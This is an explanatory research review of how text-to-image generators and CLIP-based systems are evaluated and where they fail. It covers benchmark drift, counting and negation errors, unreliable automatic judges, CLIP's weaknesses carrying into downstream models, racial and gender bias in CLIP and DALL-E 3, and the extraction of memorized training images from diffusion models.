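People rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) above Bagel and Qwen-Image, but the automatic score ranks it below both. Papers on image generators often claim gains of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than these errors.

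Kamath and colleagues call the problem benchmark drift. As generators improved, their images became less like the older photographs that GenEval's object detector was trained on. In those photographs, dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. Bagel generated a good table that didn't look like this, and the detector labelled it a bench.

With rewritten prompts, the four newest generators in the study all scored at least 94.8% with human judges, so GenEval can no longer distinguish between them. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's checker had marked wrong, and classified 190 of them as correct. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic checker, but its results are consistent with the human scores.

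### Many easy parts make a hard prompt

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement test with 800 prompts, each containing 3 to 10 elements. An element is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation, so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. People checked each element separately. Alibaba's openly available Qwen-Image, given rewritten prompts, did best. It got 85.3% of the elements right, but only 35.8% of its pictures had every element right, compared with 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

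The models almost always drew the requested objects and handled attributes well. Most errors involved counts, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". Without prompt rewriting, Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative position only 60% of the time.

The low score for whole pictures looks worse than it is. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a picture with $n$ elements would be fully correct with probability

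$$0.853^{\,n}$$

Most of the collapse on combined prompts could come from small errors adding up. If so, the expected success rate is 62% for three elements and 20% for ten, and the average over the whole range is 38%, close to the 35.8% that people found. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, take the collapse as a sign of "severe interference" between skills. There may be some interference as well, because the newest generators averaged close to zero on the most complex prompts, when at 80% per element they should have got about 11% of ten-element pictures right.

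To score GenEval 2 automatically, Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA, which asks one question per element and combines the answers:

$$\text{score} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the vision model gives to the correct answer for element $i$. If two elements get 0.95 and a third gets 0.10, the picture scores about 0.45, though a person would mark it wrong. Soft-TIFA ranks pictures well, scoring a correct picture above an incorrect one about 94% of the time, but its score is not a success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 with the original prompts, while people found only 31.0% of its pictures correct.

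### The hardest prompts in late 2026

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, put together 801 prompts that they expected the best generators to fail. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. The table gives the strict score, the percentage of pictures that met every requirement.

| Ability | GPT-Image-1 (2025) | GPT-Image-2.5 (2026) | Nano Banana Pro | FLUX.2 dev (open) |
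|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the picture | 11.4 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 1.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 2.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 1.4 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 1.3 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| World knowledge | 3.9 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Working out an unstated result | 2.9 | 6.5 | 38.1 | 1.1 |
| All nine abilities | 5.2 | 14.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |

OpenAI's models have improved steadily, though much less in world knowledge than in text or spatial reasoning. World knowledge, which covers subjects such as national flags, is the category closest to DALL-E 3's trouble with species. The open models score far lower than OpenAI's, with none above 3.5 overall. Hu and colleagues ran their tests before OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.6.

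These scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts for their difficulty. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2% on GenOlympiad, but they note that it scored 74.6% on GenExam, a test with tasks from subjects such as history, music and biology. A generator that does poorly on 12 rhyming lines of text may still spell a shop sign correctly.

### Judges that cannot count

OpenAI used GPT-4 with vision to grade DALL-E 3's images, though it was no better than chance at counting. Such a grader can pass a picture of seven cats when the prompt specified six. It can also hide progress, because its scores don't reliably rise when an image generator gets better at counting.

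Hu and colleagues show that the problem persists and explain how to reduce it. When they put 117 of their harder questions directly to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, its answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. That figure may overstate the model's ability, because most pictures fail this test, and a judge that always answered "no" could agree with people quite often.

They then had the model mark the evidence first, for example by drawing a box around each die and checking that every box contained one. A short program counted the boxes and added up the numbers. Agreement rose to 91.5%. This method takes nearly 60 readings of each picture on average, so it uses much more computation than asking once.

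The method could make the published scores too high for weaker generators. If the model can't find the objects in a picture after several attempts, Hu and colleagues leave that picture out of the score. Weaker generators lose more pictures this way, and many of those pictures may have been wrong.

### What prompt rewriting adds

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, above Nano Banana Pro's. PromptEnhancer, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised it only to 15.1, so rewriting doesn't always help much.

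**Example – The 23 dice**

An image generator prompted for 23 dice that add up to 131 has to work out which faces to show before it can draw them. A language model can do this first and prompt for 16 dice showing six and 7 showing five (96 + 35 = 131), but the generator still has to draw exactly 23 dice with the right faces.

The largest gain was on prompts of this type, where GPT-Image-2.5 went from 6.5 to 55.8. Its score for text in the picture rose from 30.4 to 62.2. This shows that many of its failures were in working out what to draw. The language model did that part, so the gains don't show that the generator can reason. On spatial and 3D reasoning, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 and a score that gives credit for partly correct pictures hardly changed, so a written description apparently doesn't help much when the difficulty is in the drawing.

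Rewriting a prompt can also help when it contains no puzzle to solve. On GenEval 2, rewriting raised the share of fully correct pictures from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1 dev, an open model, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Like DALL-E 3, FLUX probably works better with long prompts.

In both studies, the judges checked whether the picture contained what the user had asked for in the original prompt. They did not check whether the rewrite had added things the user didn't want.

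### Things the prompt rules out

Someone who asks for "a desk without a lamp" may well get a lamp. Captions usually describe what a picture contains, and Vatsa and colleagues found almost no explicit negations in training data. A generator is therefore trained on many examples of lamps but very few that show what "without" means.

In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open generators and variants with 4,800 prompts. They compared requests such as "a red cup" with "a non-red cup", and the cup had to appear in both cases, so a generator couldn't pass by leaving it out. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt negated the colour. The negated request should be easier, because a generator that drew the cup in one of the test's ten colours at random would pass 90% of the time. The low score suggests that the word "red" tends to produce a red cup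 even when the prompt negates it.

The effect of negation varied with the type of request. For "near" and "far from", accuracy was 45.8% without negation and 43.2% with it. Replacing the text encoder in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to handle negation raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so a better encoder isn't enough when the rest of the generator stays the same.

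Negation also makes vision models less reliable judges of images. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight vision models whether a bench was wooden, and then whether it was non-wooden. All eight models' answers agreed less with people's on the negated question. The researchers avoided the problem by scoring pictures with object detectors and measurements.

OpenAI's and Google's generators do somewhat better than the open ones, according to Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. Each test item has a positive prompt and a negated one, such as a lit lamp and an unlit lamp. Other models estimate how strongly the thing appears in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the index is the difference:

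$$\text{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

A perfect index would be close to 1. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09, and the three open models scored at most 0.038. Pictures made from prompts that asked for the thing averaged only about 0.64, so an index of 0.09 means the score fell to roughly 0.55 when the prompt said to leave it out.

These numbers exaggerate the failure. Gautam and colleagues found the unwanted thing clearly present in both pictures for only 8% to 19% of the items, and partly suppressed in another 9% to 25%. In most of the rest, the thing was too faint to judge, even in the picture meant to include it. They say the index depends on its judges, and they did not test OpenAI's image models from 2026. Still, a company that needs an advertisement without children, or a product photograph without a logo, should check every picture.

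Rewriting the prompt should help here, because a language model can change "a non-red cup" to "a blue cup" or leave the lamp out of the description.

### Plausible errors in pictures and in text

Language-only models also produce plausible falsehoods, but they can leave out details they would otherwise have to invent. A language model describing a street in Lisbon in 1920 can write only that trams ran past the shops. An image generator has to give each tram a shape and a colour, put something on every shop sign and draw a particular number of people on the pavement.

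Many of these details may be wrong without contradicting the prompt. If the tram is a type that never ran in Lisbon, a judge that checks the picture against the prompt will pass it, because the prompt only specified a tram. A false sentence is usually easier to check, because a reader can look up the claim. To find the mistake in the picture, the reader has to know about trams or suspect that something is wrong.

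Hu and colleagues made a fairly direct comparison by asking two language models to draw in code. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote web pages that drew the requested pictures, and met every requirement 40.5% and 37.5% of the time, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro. Both GPT models accept images as input, but here they produced only text. Code has an advantage for counting because a program can repeat a drawing command exactly 35 times.

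This result also weakens one explanation for the errors. Vatsa and colleagues argue that attention, the mechanism that lets a network relate different parts of its input, is unsuited to strict logic. But most language models use attention too, so attention is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The drawings made with code were less attractive. An automatic judge gave the drawings from both language models 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Code is probably the better choice for a diagram that needs exactly 35 parts, but it is a poor choice for an image that should look like a photograph.

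## Do CLIP's faults pass to the systems built on it?

Some of CLIP's faults pass to the systems built on it, most directly to those that use only its similarity score or its single embedding of an image or text. Systems that use more of the encoder's output can recover details that CLIP's score misses, though many then fail to use them. The claim by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford that every adapted model inherits its foundation model's defects is therefore too strong for CLIP. They are more careful in a later chapter, where they write that homogenization "might cause uniform failures" and is not inevitable.

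### Where CLIP sits in other systems

Developers have used CLIP as a component in at least six ways:

| Use | Part of CLIP | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for the LAION datasets | Both encoders | CLIP scores each web image against its caption, and low-scoring pairs are left out |
| Text encoder in Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | It turns the prompt into embeddings that guide the removal of noise |
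| Image encoder in LLaVA and similar models | Image encoder | A small module converts its output into input for a language model |
| CLIP score | Both encoders | The similarity between a generated image and its prompt serves as a grade |
| Captioner for DALL-E 3's training images | Image encoder | A language model writes a caption from CLIP's embedding of the picture |
| DALL-E 3's filter for sexual images | Image encoder | A small model predicts a safety score from CLIP's embedding |

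Images that CLIP confuses usually have similar embeddings, not identical ones. For two embeddings of length 1, the distance between them is

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\,C(a,b)}$$

where $C$ is their cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.95, the distance is about 0.32, and the two arrows are 18 degrees apart. A later component can learn to use that difference if its training gives it a reason to.

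DALL-E 3's filter for sexual images uses CLIP's image encoder. OpenAI tested the filter on 64 images that it should have caught, many of which had only a small offensive area. The first version caught one. OpenAI then tuned the training settings, cleaned up the labels and added training images in which a sexual picture covered a fifth of a harmless one. These changes raised the number caught to 41 without altering CLIP's encoder. Checking three overlapping parts of each image raised it to 50. CLIP therefore didn't cause most of the early misses, though it may have caused some of the remaining 14.

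### MultiMon and the text encoder

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, tested whether CLIP's confusions about text lead to errors in image generators. Their system, MultiMon, works in three steps:

1. It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings. It leaves out pairs that a text-only model, DistilRoBERTa, also rates as similar.
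2. A language model, such as GPT-4, reads these pairs and describes the kinds of confusion they have in common.
3. The language model writes new pairs of each kind, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP gives them similar embeddings too.

One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 identified 14 kinds of confusion, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. Without the collected pairs, language models named only 2 of the 14.

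Tong and colleagues then gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators, randomly choosing Midjourney 5.1 or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion for each pair. Two of the researchers judged the images without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of control pairs, which GPT-4 had written after seeing randomly chosen captions. The failure rate also rose with the CLIP similarity between the two descriptions in a pair. This is good evidence that CLIP's confusions predict errors in image generators.

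This is weaker evidence that CLIP causes the failures. Tong and colleagues tried 27 of their prompts on two generators that don't use CLIP's text encoder, DALL-E 3 and DeepFloyd (which uses T5), and about 70% of the results from each were wrong. The prompts came from figures in their paper that show other generators failing, so a high failure rate is not surprising. Still, prompts with negations or exact numbers are evidently hard for generators whichever text encoder they use. Elfatairy and colleagues found that a better text encoder hardly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5's handling of negation, which also suggests that the encoder is only part of the problem.

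Where CLIP causes the generators' faults, repairing CLIP alone would not fix them. Tong and colleagues point out that developers would have to retrain most of the generators on the repaired model's embeddings.

### "Eyes Wide Shut?" and the image encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same idea to images. The researchers searched ImageNet and part of LAION for pairs of pictures whose embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. To make sure the pictures differed, they kept only pairs with a similarity below 0.6 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They call these "CLIP-blind pairs".

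The researchers looked for the visible difference in each of 150 pairs of pictures and wrote 300 questions about these differences, one for each picture, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing between two options would earn credit for a pair 25% of the time.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. The models were scored on pairs of questions, and the volunteers would have got about 92% of the pairs right if their mistakes were independent. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini also beat guessing, but Google's Bard and the open models did not. As on Winoground, a model can fall below chance by giving the same answer for both pictures.

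The researchers also checked whether the question format caused the low scores. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the options and 37.3% when they used numbers instead of letters to label them, so the format made little difference.

"Eyes Wide Shut?" used GPT-4 to help sort its questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting, colour and viewpoint. It then built a second test with 15 image-text pairs for each pattern and ran ten CLIP-type encoders on it. OpenAI's best CLIP matched 20.0% of the pairs correctly, and none of the orientation pairs. The best encoder, a DFN model, reached 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object.

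Finally, the researchers measured how CLIP's scores on the nine patterns correlate with those of five multimodal language models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Model | Correlation with CLIP's scores |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 |
| Bard | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.72 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are publicly known to use CLIP-type encoders, and the paper concludes that CLIP's weaknesses transfer to them. The correlations are only weak evidence for this. Each is calculated from nine points, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.4 to 0.8 for GPT-4V. Gemini's correlation was as high as InstructBLIP's, although Google had not said that Gemini used CLIP, so some patterns may be hard for every model.

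A better test is to change the encoder. When the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 the output of DINOv2 as well as CLIP's, its score on the 150 pairs rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, so the encoder matters. But the original LLaVA, with the same CLIP encoder and image size as LLaVA-1.5, scored only 6.0%. The improvement to 24.7% came from other changes, including a newer language model and about four times as many examples in the last stage of training.

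### The same encoder with better results

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged. Both models had to match pictures with captions. The scores below are again for pairs, and guessing would score 25%.

| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right of another object | 1.9% | 93.2% |
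| On or under another object | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| Winoground | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| Pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?* | 14.0% | 36.0% |

LLaVA-1.5's last score is higher than the 24.7% in the original study, which used a different version of the model and a different scoring method. LLaVA-1.5 got all its information about the picture from CLIP's encoder, so its score of 93.2% on left and right shows that the encoder had captured the positions.

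The difference lies mainly in which output each model uses. CLIP's encoder produces one embedding that summarises the image and 576 others, one for each patch. CLIP's similarity score uses only the summary, while LLaVA-1.5 uses only the patches. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone, its score on the left-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. (They compared it with their own retrained LLaVA-1.5, which was weaker than the original.)

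*Eyes Wide Shut?* selected its image pairs using the similarity of their CLIP summary embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 never receives those embeddings, so that similarity cannot directly cause its wrong answers. The patch embeddings it does receive may have related weaknesses, but showing this requires separate evidence.

The question also helps the model find the right detail. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a matching model that, like CLIP, compares one embedding per image with one per caption. It scored 95.1% on the left-right pairs when it received the question along with the image, and zero when it received only the image. CLIP has to summarise an image without the question, so it can't favour the details that are relevant to it.

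If OpenAI gave DALL-E 3's captioner only the summary embedding, the captioner's errors about position could well be inherited from CLIP. OpenAI describes the embedding as compressed but does not say which CLIP output it used.

### When the language model doesn't use the information

Other researchers have looked for the point at which information gets lost inside a multimodal language model. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one particular fact from a model's internal numbers. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, placed probes after the image encoder and after the module that connects it to the language model, and compared them with the model's written answers. These are the results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5:

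| Task | Probe after encoder | Probe after connecting module | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Position (above, below, left, right) | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dog breeds, almost all the information reaches the language model, but very little of it appears in its answers. Chandhok and colleagues suggest this is because only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 were about breeds. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since they were trained on labelled examples of the exact task.

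On questions about position, the model's written answers are more accurate than the probe's, and Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the encoder losing the information. Their probe probably underestimates the encoder, because it first averages the patch embeddings, which discards much of the information about where things are. Li and colleagues' result on left and right fits this explanation better.

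*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss on tasks that need no outside knowledge. One task is to decide which of two objects is closer to the camera. A depth estimate read directly from CLIP's encoder gave the right answer 85.2% of the time. A language model connected to the same encoder was right 62.3% of the time, and 61.8% when it received a blank image, so the picture contributed almost nothing to its answers.

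DINOv2 beat the other three encoders on five of the six tasks when the researchers read its output directly, but the multimodal model built on it was not the best on any of them. Probes showed that the visual information mostly survived until the last layers of the language model. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connecting module.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that CLIP and SigLIP encoders held enough information to tell whether two circles overlap, although the full vision language models often answered wrongly. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), multimodal models do much better on things that have names. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap, which suggests that they compare words more readily than visual details.

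But a language model can make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the image features in three CLIP-based models and found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the encoder missed a detail or the language model ignored it. Three kinds of test can help:

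- **Reading the encoder's output directly.** If a simple probe finds the answer, the information was there. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that it cannot read.
- **Changing one part at a time.** If a new encoder fixes the error and retraining the language model doesn't, the encoder is the likelier cause.
- **Comparing errors across systems.** Models that share an encoder should fail on the same pictures more often than equally accurate models with different encoders.

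The last test needs a baseline. If two models are each wrong on 30% of the pictures and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9%. A shared error rate of 20% would be well above that, but some of the excess could come from pictures that are hard for every model. Testing a third model with a different encoder and similar training can show how much of the overlap comes from difficulty alone.

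On present evidence, failures on dog breeds and depth come mostly from the language model and its training. The cause of failures on the 150 pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* is less clear, because adding a second encoder and changing other parts of LLaVA both raised the score. Running probes on the patch embeddings of those pictures would help identify the cause.

### Training and grading with the same model

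Using CLIP at several stages can hide its faults. LAION's creators used CLIP to choose image-caption pairs, developers trained image generators on those pairs, and researchers graded the generated images by CLIP score. If CLIP cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, the filter lets it into the training data and the CLIP score doesn't reveal it in the generated images.

**Example – Two generators with the same grade**

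Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a cat and a dog a similarity of 0.30 with the caption "a cat to the left of a dog", whichever side the cat is on. One generator always puts the cat on the left. Another does so half the time. Both get a CLIP score of 30, so the score suggests that they are equally good. The filter would also have kept training pictures with the cat on the wrong side. (The figures are invented.)

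CLIP's similarity scores rise when a picture contains words from the caption, so a generator could gain undeserved points by writing part of the prompt into the image. Versions of Stable Diffusion that encode their prompts with CLIP may receive nearly the same input for "a few cups" and "many cups", and a CLIP score would also barely distinguish the resulting images.

A CLIP score is useful for a rough check, such as whether the picture shows a dog at all. For position, counting or negation, researchers need human judges or an automated judge that has passed a test of that skill. A multimodal language model is often a better judge than CLIP, as the results on left and right show. But if it uses CLIP's image encoder, as LLaVA-1.5 does, some of the circularity remains.

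### How much current systems depend on CLIP

Many open multimodal models still use CLIP or a relative such as SigLIP 2, which also aligns images with text, according to the September university lecture *CLIP → SigLIP 2* (Xia and Liu, 2026). Replacing CLIP with one of these relatives removes errors specific to OpenAI's model and data, but weaknesses that come from the shared training method may remain. On the nine-pattern test, which predates SigLIP 2, the two SigLIP models scored 37% to 38% overall and at most 27% on orientation.

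Joining a ready-made language model to an image encoder is also still common. *A failure of Imagination* (October 2026) calls the design popular and studies it in Qwen and Pixtral models. Some developers also train the encoder further with the language model. Fu and colleagues tested three such models, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, and again found that reading the encoder directly gave better results than asking the model.

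Image generators depend less on CLIP than they did in 2022. DALL-E 3 replaced CLIP's text encoder with T5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which encoders its current image models use, so outsiders can't tell which of CLIP's faults, if any, those models inherited.

### Shared errors in language-only models

Language-only models can pass on faults in the same way. Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on T5, which learned from text alone, and found eight kinds of confusion. On average, 77.3% of the new text pairs written for each kind had similar T5 embeddings. One kind involved ambiguous pronouns, and the researchers show examples that went wrong in DeepFloyd, which uses T5, but not in the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion XL. They also list differences in time as a fault found only in T5, though their search had also found it in CLIP.

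Models that learn from the same data can also share errors, even without a common base model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data appears to make several systems more likely to fail the same people. The finding isn't specific to language models, but the paper warns that language processing is especially exposed to this problem if nearly all its systems come to rely on one or a few foundation models.

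A multimodal model can inherit faults from its language model as well as from its image encoder. Fu and colleagues found that the models they tested chose each multiple-choice option about as often with a blank image as with the real one. They attribute this to biases in the language model, and fine-tuning it did the most to correct them.

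## What do these models take over from their training data?

CLIP and DALL-E 3 both learned stereotypes from their training data, and these affected how CLIP labelled faces and which people DALL-E 3 drew. Other image generators have reproduced individual training pictures almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. Planting a few hundred false examples among millions can also change how a CLIP-type model behaves. Language models have all of these problems too, but a picture of a person usually has to show their appearance, which a text can leave out.

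### How CLIP labelled photographs of faces

When OpenAI released CLIP, it reported a test on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces designed to balance race, gender and age. CLIP had to choose one label for each face. The list had one label for men and one for women in each of FairFace's seven racial categories. OpenAI then added seven labels that CLIP should never have chosen. Four were for animals, including "gorilla" and "chimpanzee", and the others were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

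| FairFace category | Given a crime-related label | Given an animal label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave an animal label to 4.9% of all faces, but to 14.4% of Black faces, nearly twice the next highest rate. This error repeats an old racist insult, so it does harm that an average error rate doesn't capture. The crime-related labels follow a less familiar pattern, with the highest rates for White and Indian faces. CLIP gave these labels to 16.5% of men's faces and 9.8% of women's.

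A standard accuracy test would not have revealed any of this, because CLIP identified gender correctly more than 95% of the time in every racial category on the same collection.

### How the list of labels changed the errors

CLIP made these errors most often with people under 20. OpenAI then added the label "child" and repeated the test. The table shows the share of faces that received a crime-related or animal label.

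| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |

CLIP always picks something from its list, and the original list had no good label for a child.

**Example – A missing label**

Suppose a photograph of a seven-year-old has a similarity of 0.200 with the best of the labels for men and women and 0.205 with "suspicious person". With CLIP's multiplier of 100, "suspicious person" wins with a probability of 62%. If the developer adds "child", which has a similarity of 0.260, the new label gets more than 99%. (The similarities are invented.)

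The extra label doesn't change CLIP's embeddings, so the photograph is still slightly closer to "suspicious person" than to the labels for adults. Adding the label made almost no difference to the results for people over 20. A better list of labels can therefore prevent errors caused by a missing option, but the associations stay in the model.

The probability threshold a developer chooses also affects which labels CLIP gives to people. OpenAI tested this on official photographs of members of the United States Congress, keeping every label above the threshold. At 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

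OpenAI called these tests preliminary, and a different list of labels would give different numbers. In the DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI cites later research by Wolfe and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that contrastive models trained on images and text from the web have a bias towards sexual objectification.

### Who appeared in DALL-E 3's pictures

According to OpenAI, DALL-E 3 drew people as White, female and young by default, and tended towards a Western point of view and conventional ideals of beauty. Its associations with disability were cruder, and it often drew blind people with something over their eyes and deaf people with something over their ears.

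Cleaning the data can introduce biases. OpenAI found that its filters for sexual images removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It gave two possible reasons: the web contains more sexualised images of women, and the filter itself may have learned a bias. For example, if a filter removes 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men, a set with 1,000 of each is left with 900 pictures of women and 980 of men. OpenAI later made the broad filters less strict for DALL-E 3, partly to correct this.

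OpenAI's main remedy was to have ChatGPT vary people's appearance when it rewrote prompts, so "a portrait of a veterinarian" could produce portraits of several different people. The table gives OpenAI's scores for how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines, including the three mentioned earlier.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
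|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Improved | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Better instructions alone added 3.2 points, while a second rewrite of the prompt added 10 to 13. OpenAI launched without the second rewrite and so gave up most of the available improvement. The scores are for the prompts, not the pictures, for which the system card gives examples from before and after the change.

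Rewriting also had side effects. When a user's prompt described tiny potato kings on thrones, the rewritten version added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, standing among the potato citizens. One added word could also affect more than the person it described. Adding only "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. In a picture of two musicians, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. The word "African" did not have this effect.

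No mix of people in generated images is obviously correct, and OpenAI acknowledged that its default might not match the population of any particular country or culture. ChatGPT adjusted the mix by rewriting prompts, which left DALL-E 3's own defaults unchanged, so they could return wherever the rewriting failed.

### Why a text can leave appearance out

Image generators have to draw details that text can leave out, such as a person's age, skin colour and gender. If a user asks for 20 pictures of a vet, the pattern in these details becomes easy to see.

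An image generator can also exaggerate the pattern in its data. Suppose 70% of the training pictures of vets show a woman. A generator that matched the data exactly would draw a woman 70% of the time. A generator that favours the most typical picture might do so 95% of the time, which would leave male vets almost invisible. (The figures are invented.)

Language models also have stereotypes. OpenAI compared CLIP's links between gender and occupation with those that Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported in 2016 for word embeddings, which learn from text alone. Such associations appear when a text needs a pronoun, a name or a physical description. When GPT-4 rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3, it filled in missing details that an image generator would otherwise have to supply, and OpenAI warned that the rewritten prompts could also be biased. A fair comparison would therefore ask a language model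 to describe a vet's appearance, because counting stereotypes in its ordinary answers would make it look less biased than it is.

### When a generated picture counts as a copy

A generative model has memorized a training example if someone can get the model to reproduce it. For text, researchers usually require a word-for-word match. That rule doesn't work for pictures, because two pictures can look identical even though almost every pixel differs slightly. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, therefore measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

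$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values in each picture. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance from a training picture was at most 0.15. If half the values match exactly and the other half differ by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is about 0.14 and the picture just qualifies. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by only about 0.02.

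This definition is strict. Stable Diffusion could produce a recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but the researchers didn't count it because every training picture was more than 0.3 away. They point out that such a picture can still harm someone's privacy.

Diffusion models can memorize pictures because they are trained to predict the noise added to training images. If the same picture appears hundreds of times with much the same caption, a model can predict that noise better by learning the picture in detail.

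### How many copies researchers found

Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, whose 160 million training images were public, in four steps:

1. They used CLIP embeddings to find training pictures that appeared many times, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total.
3. They looked for captions that gave nearly the same picture at least 10 times out of 500. Random noise normally leads to a different picture each time, so repetition suggests a memorized one.
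4. They compared these pictures with the training data.

A search by distance found 94 copies, and near-copies identified by eye brought the total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, even though the captions were chosen as the most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Recognisable people were the main subject of 58% of the copies, and 35% of the originals had an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

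The count is a minimum for Stable Diffusion, because other prompts or more attempts might have produced more copies. It is also a poor guide to ordinary use. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods needed outside help, such as known captions, access to the training set or filtering huge numbers of pictures.

Imagen, a private Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures. Nasr and colleagues call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. If all 109 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its own top 1,000, its rate would be 10.9%, compared with Imagen's 2.3%. A more convincing test used unusual pictures, which have few close neighbours in the training data. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and those 3 each appeared only once in its data, while Stable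 Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen was more than twice as large and trained for longer on fewer pictures, which probably made memorization easier.

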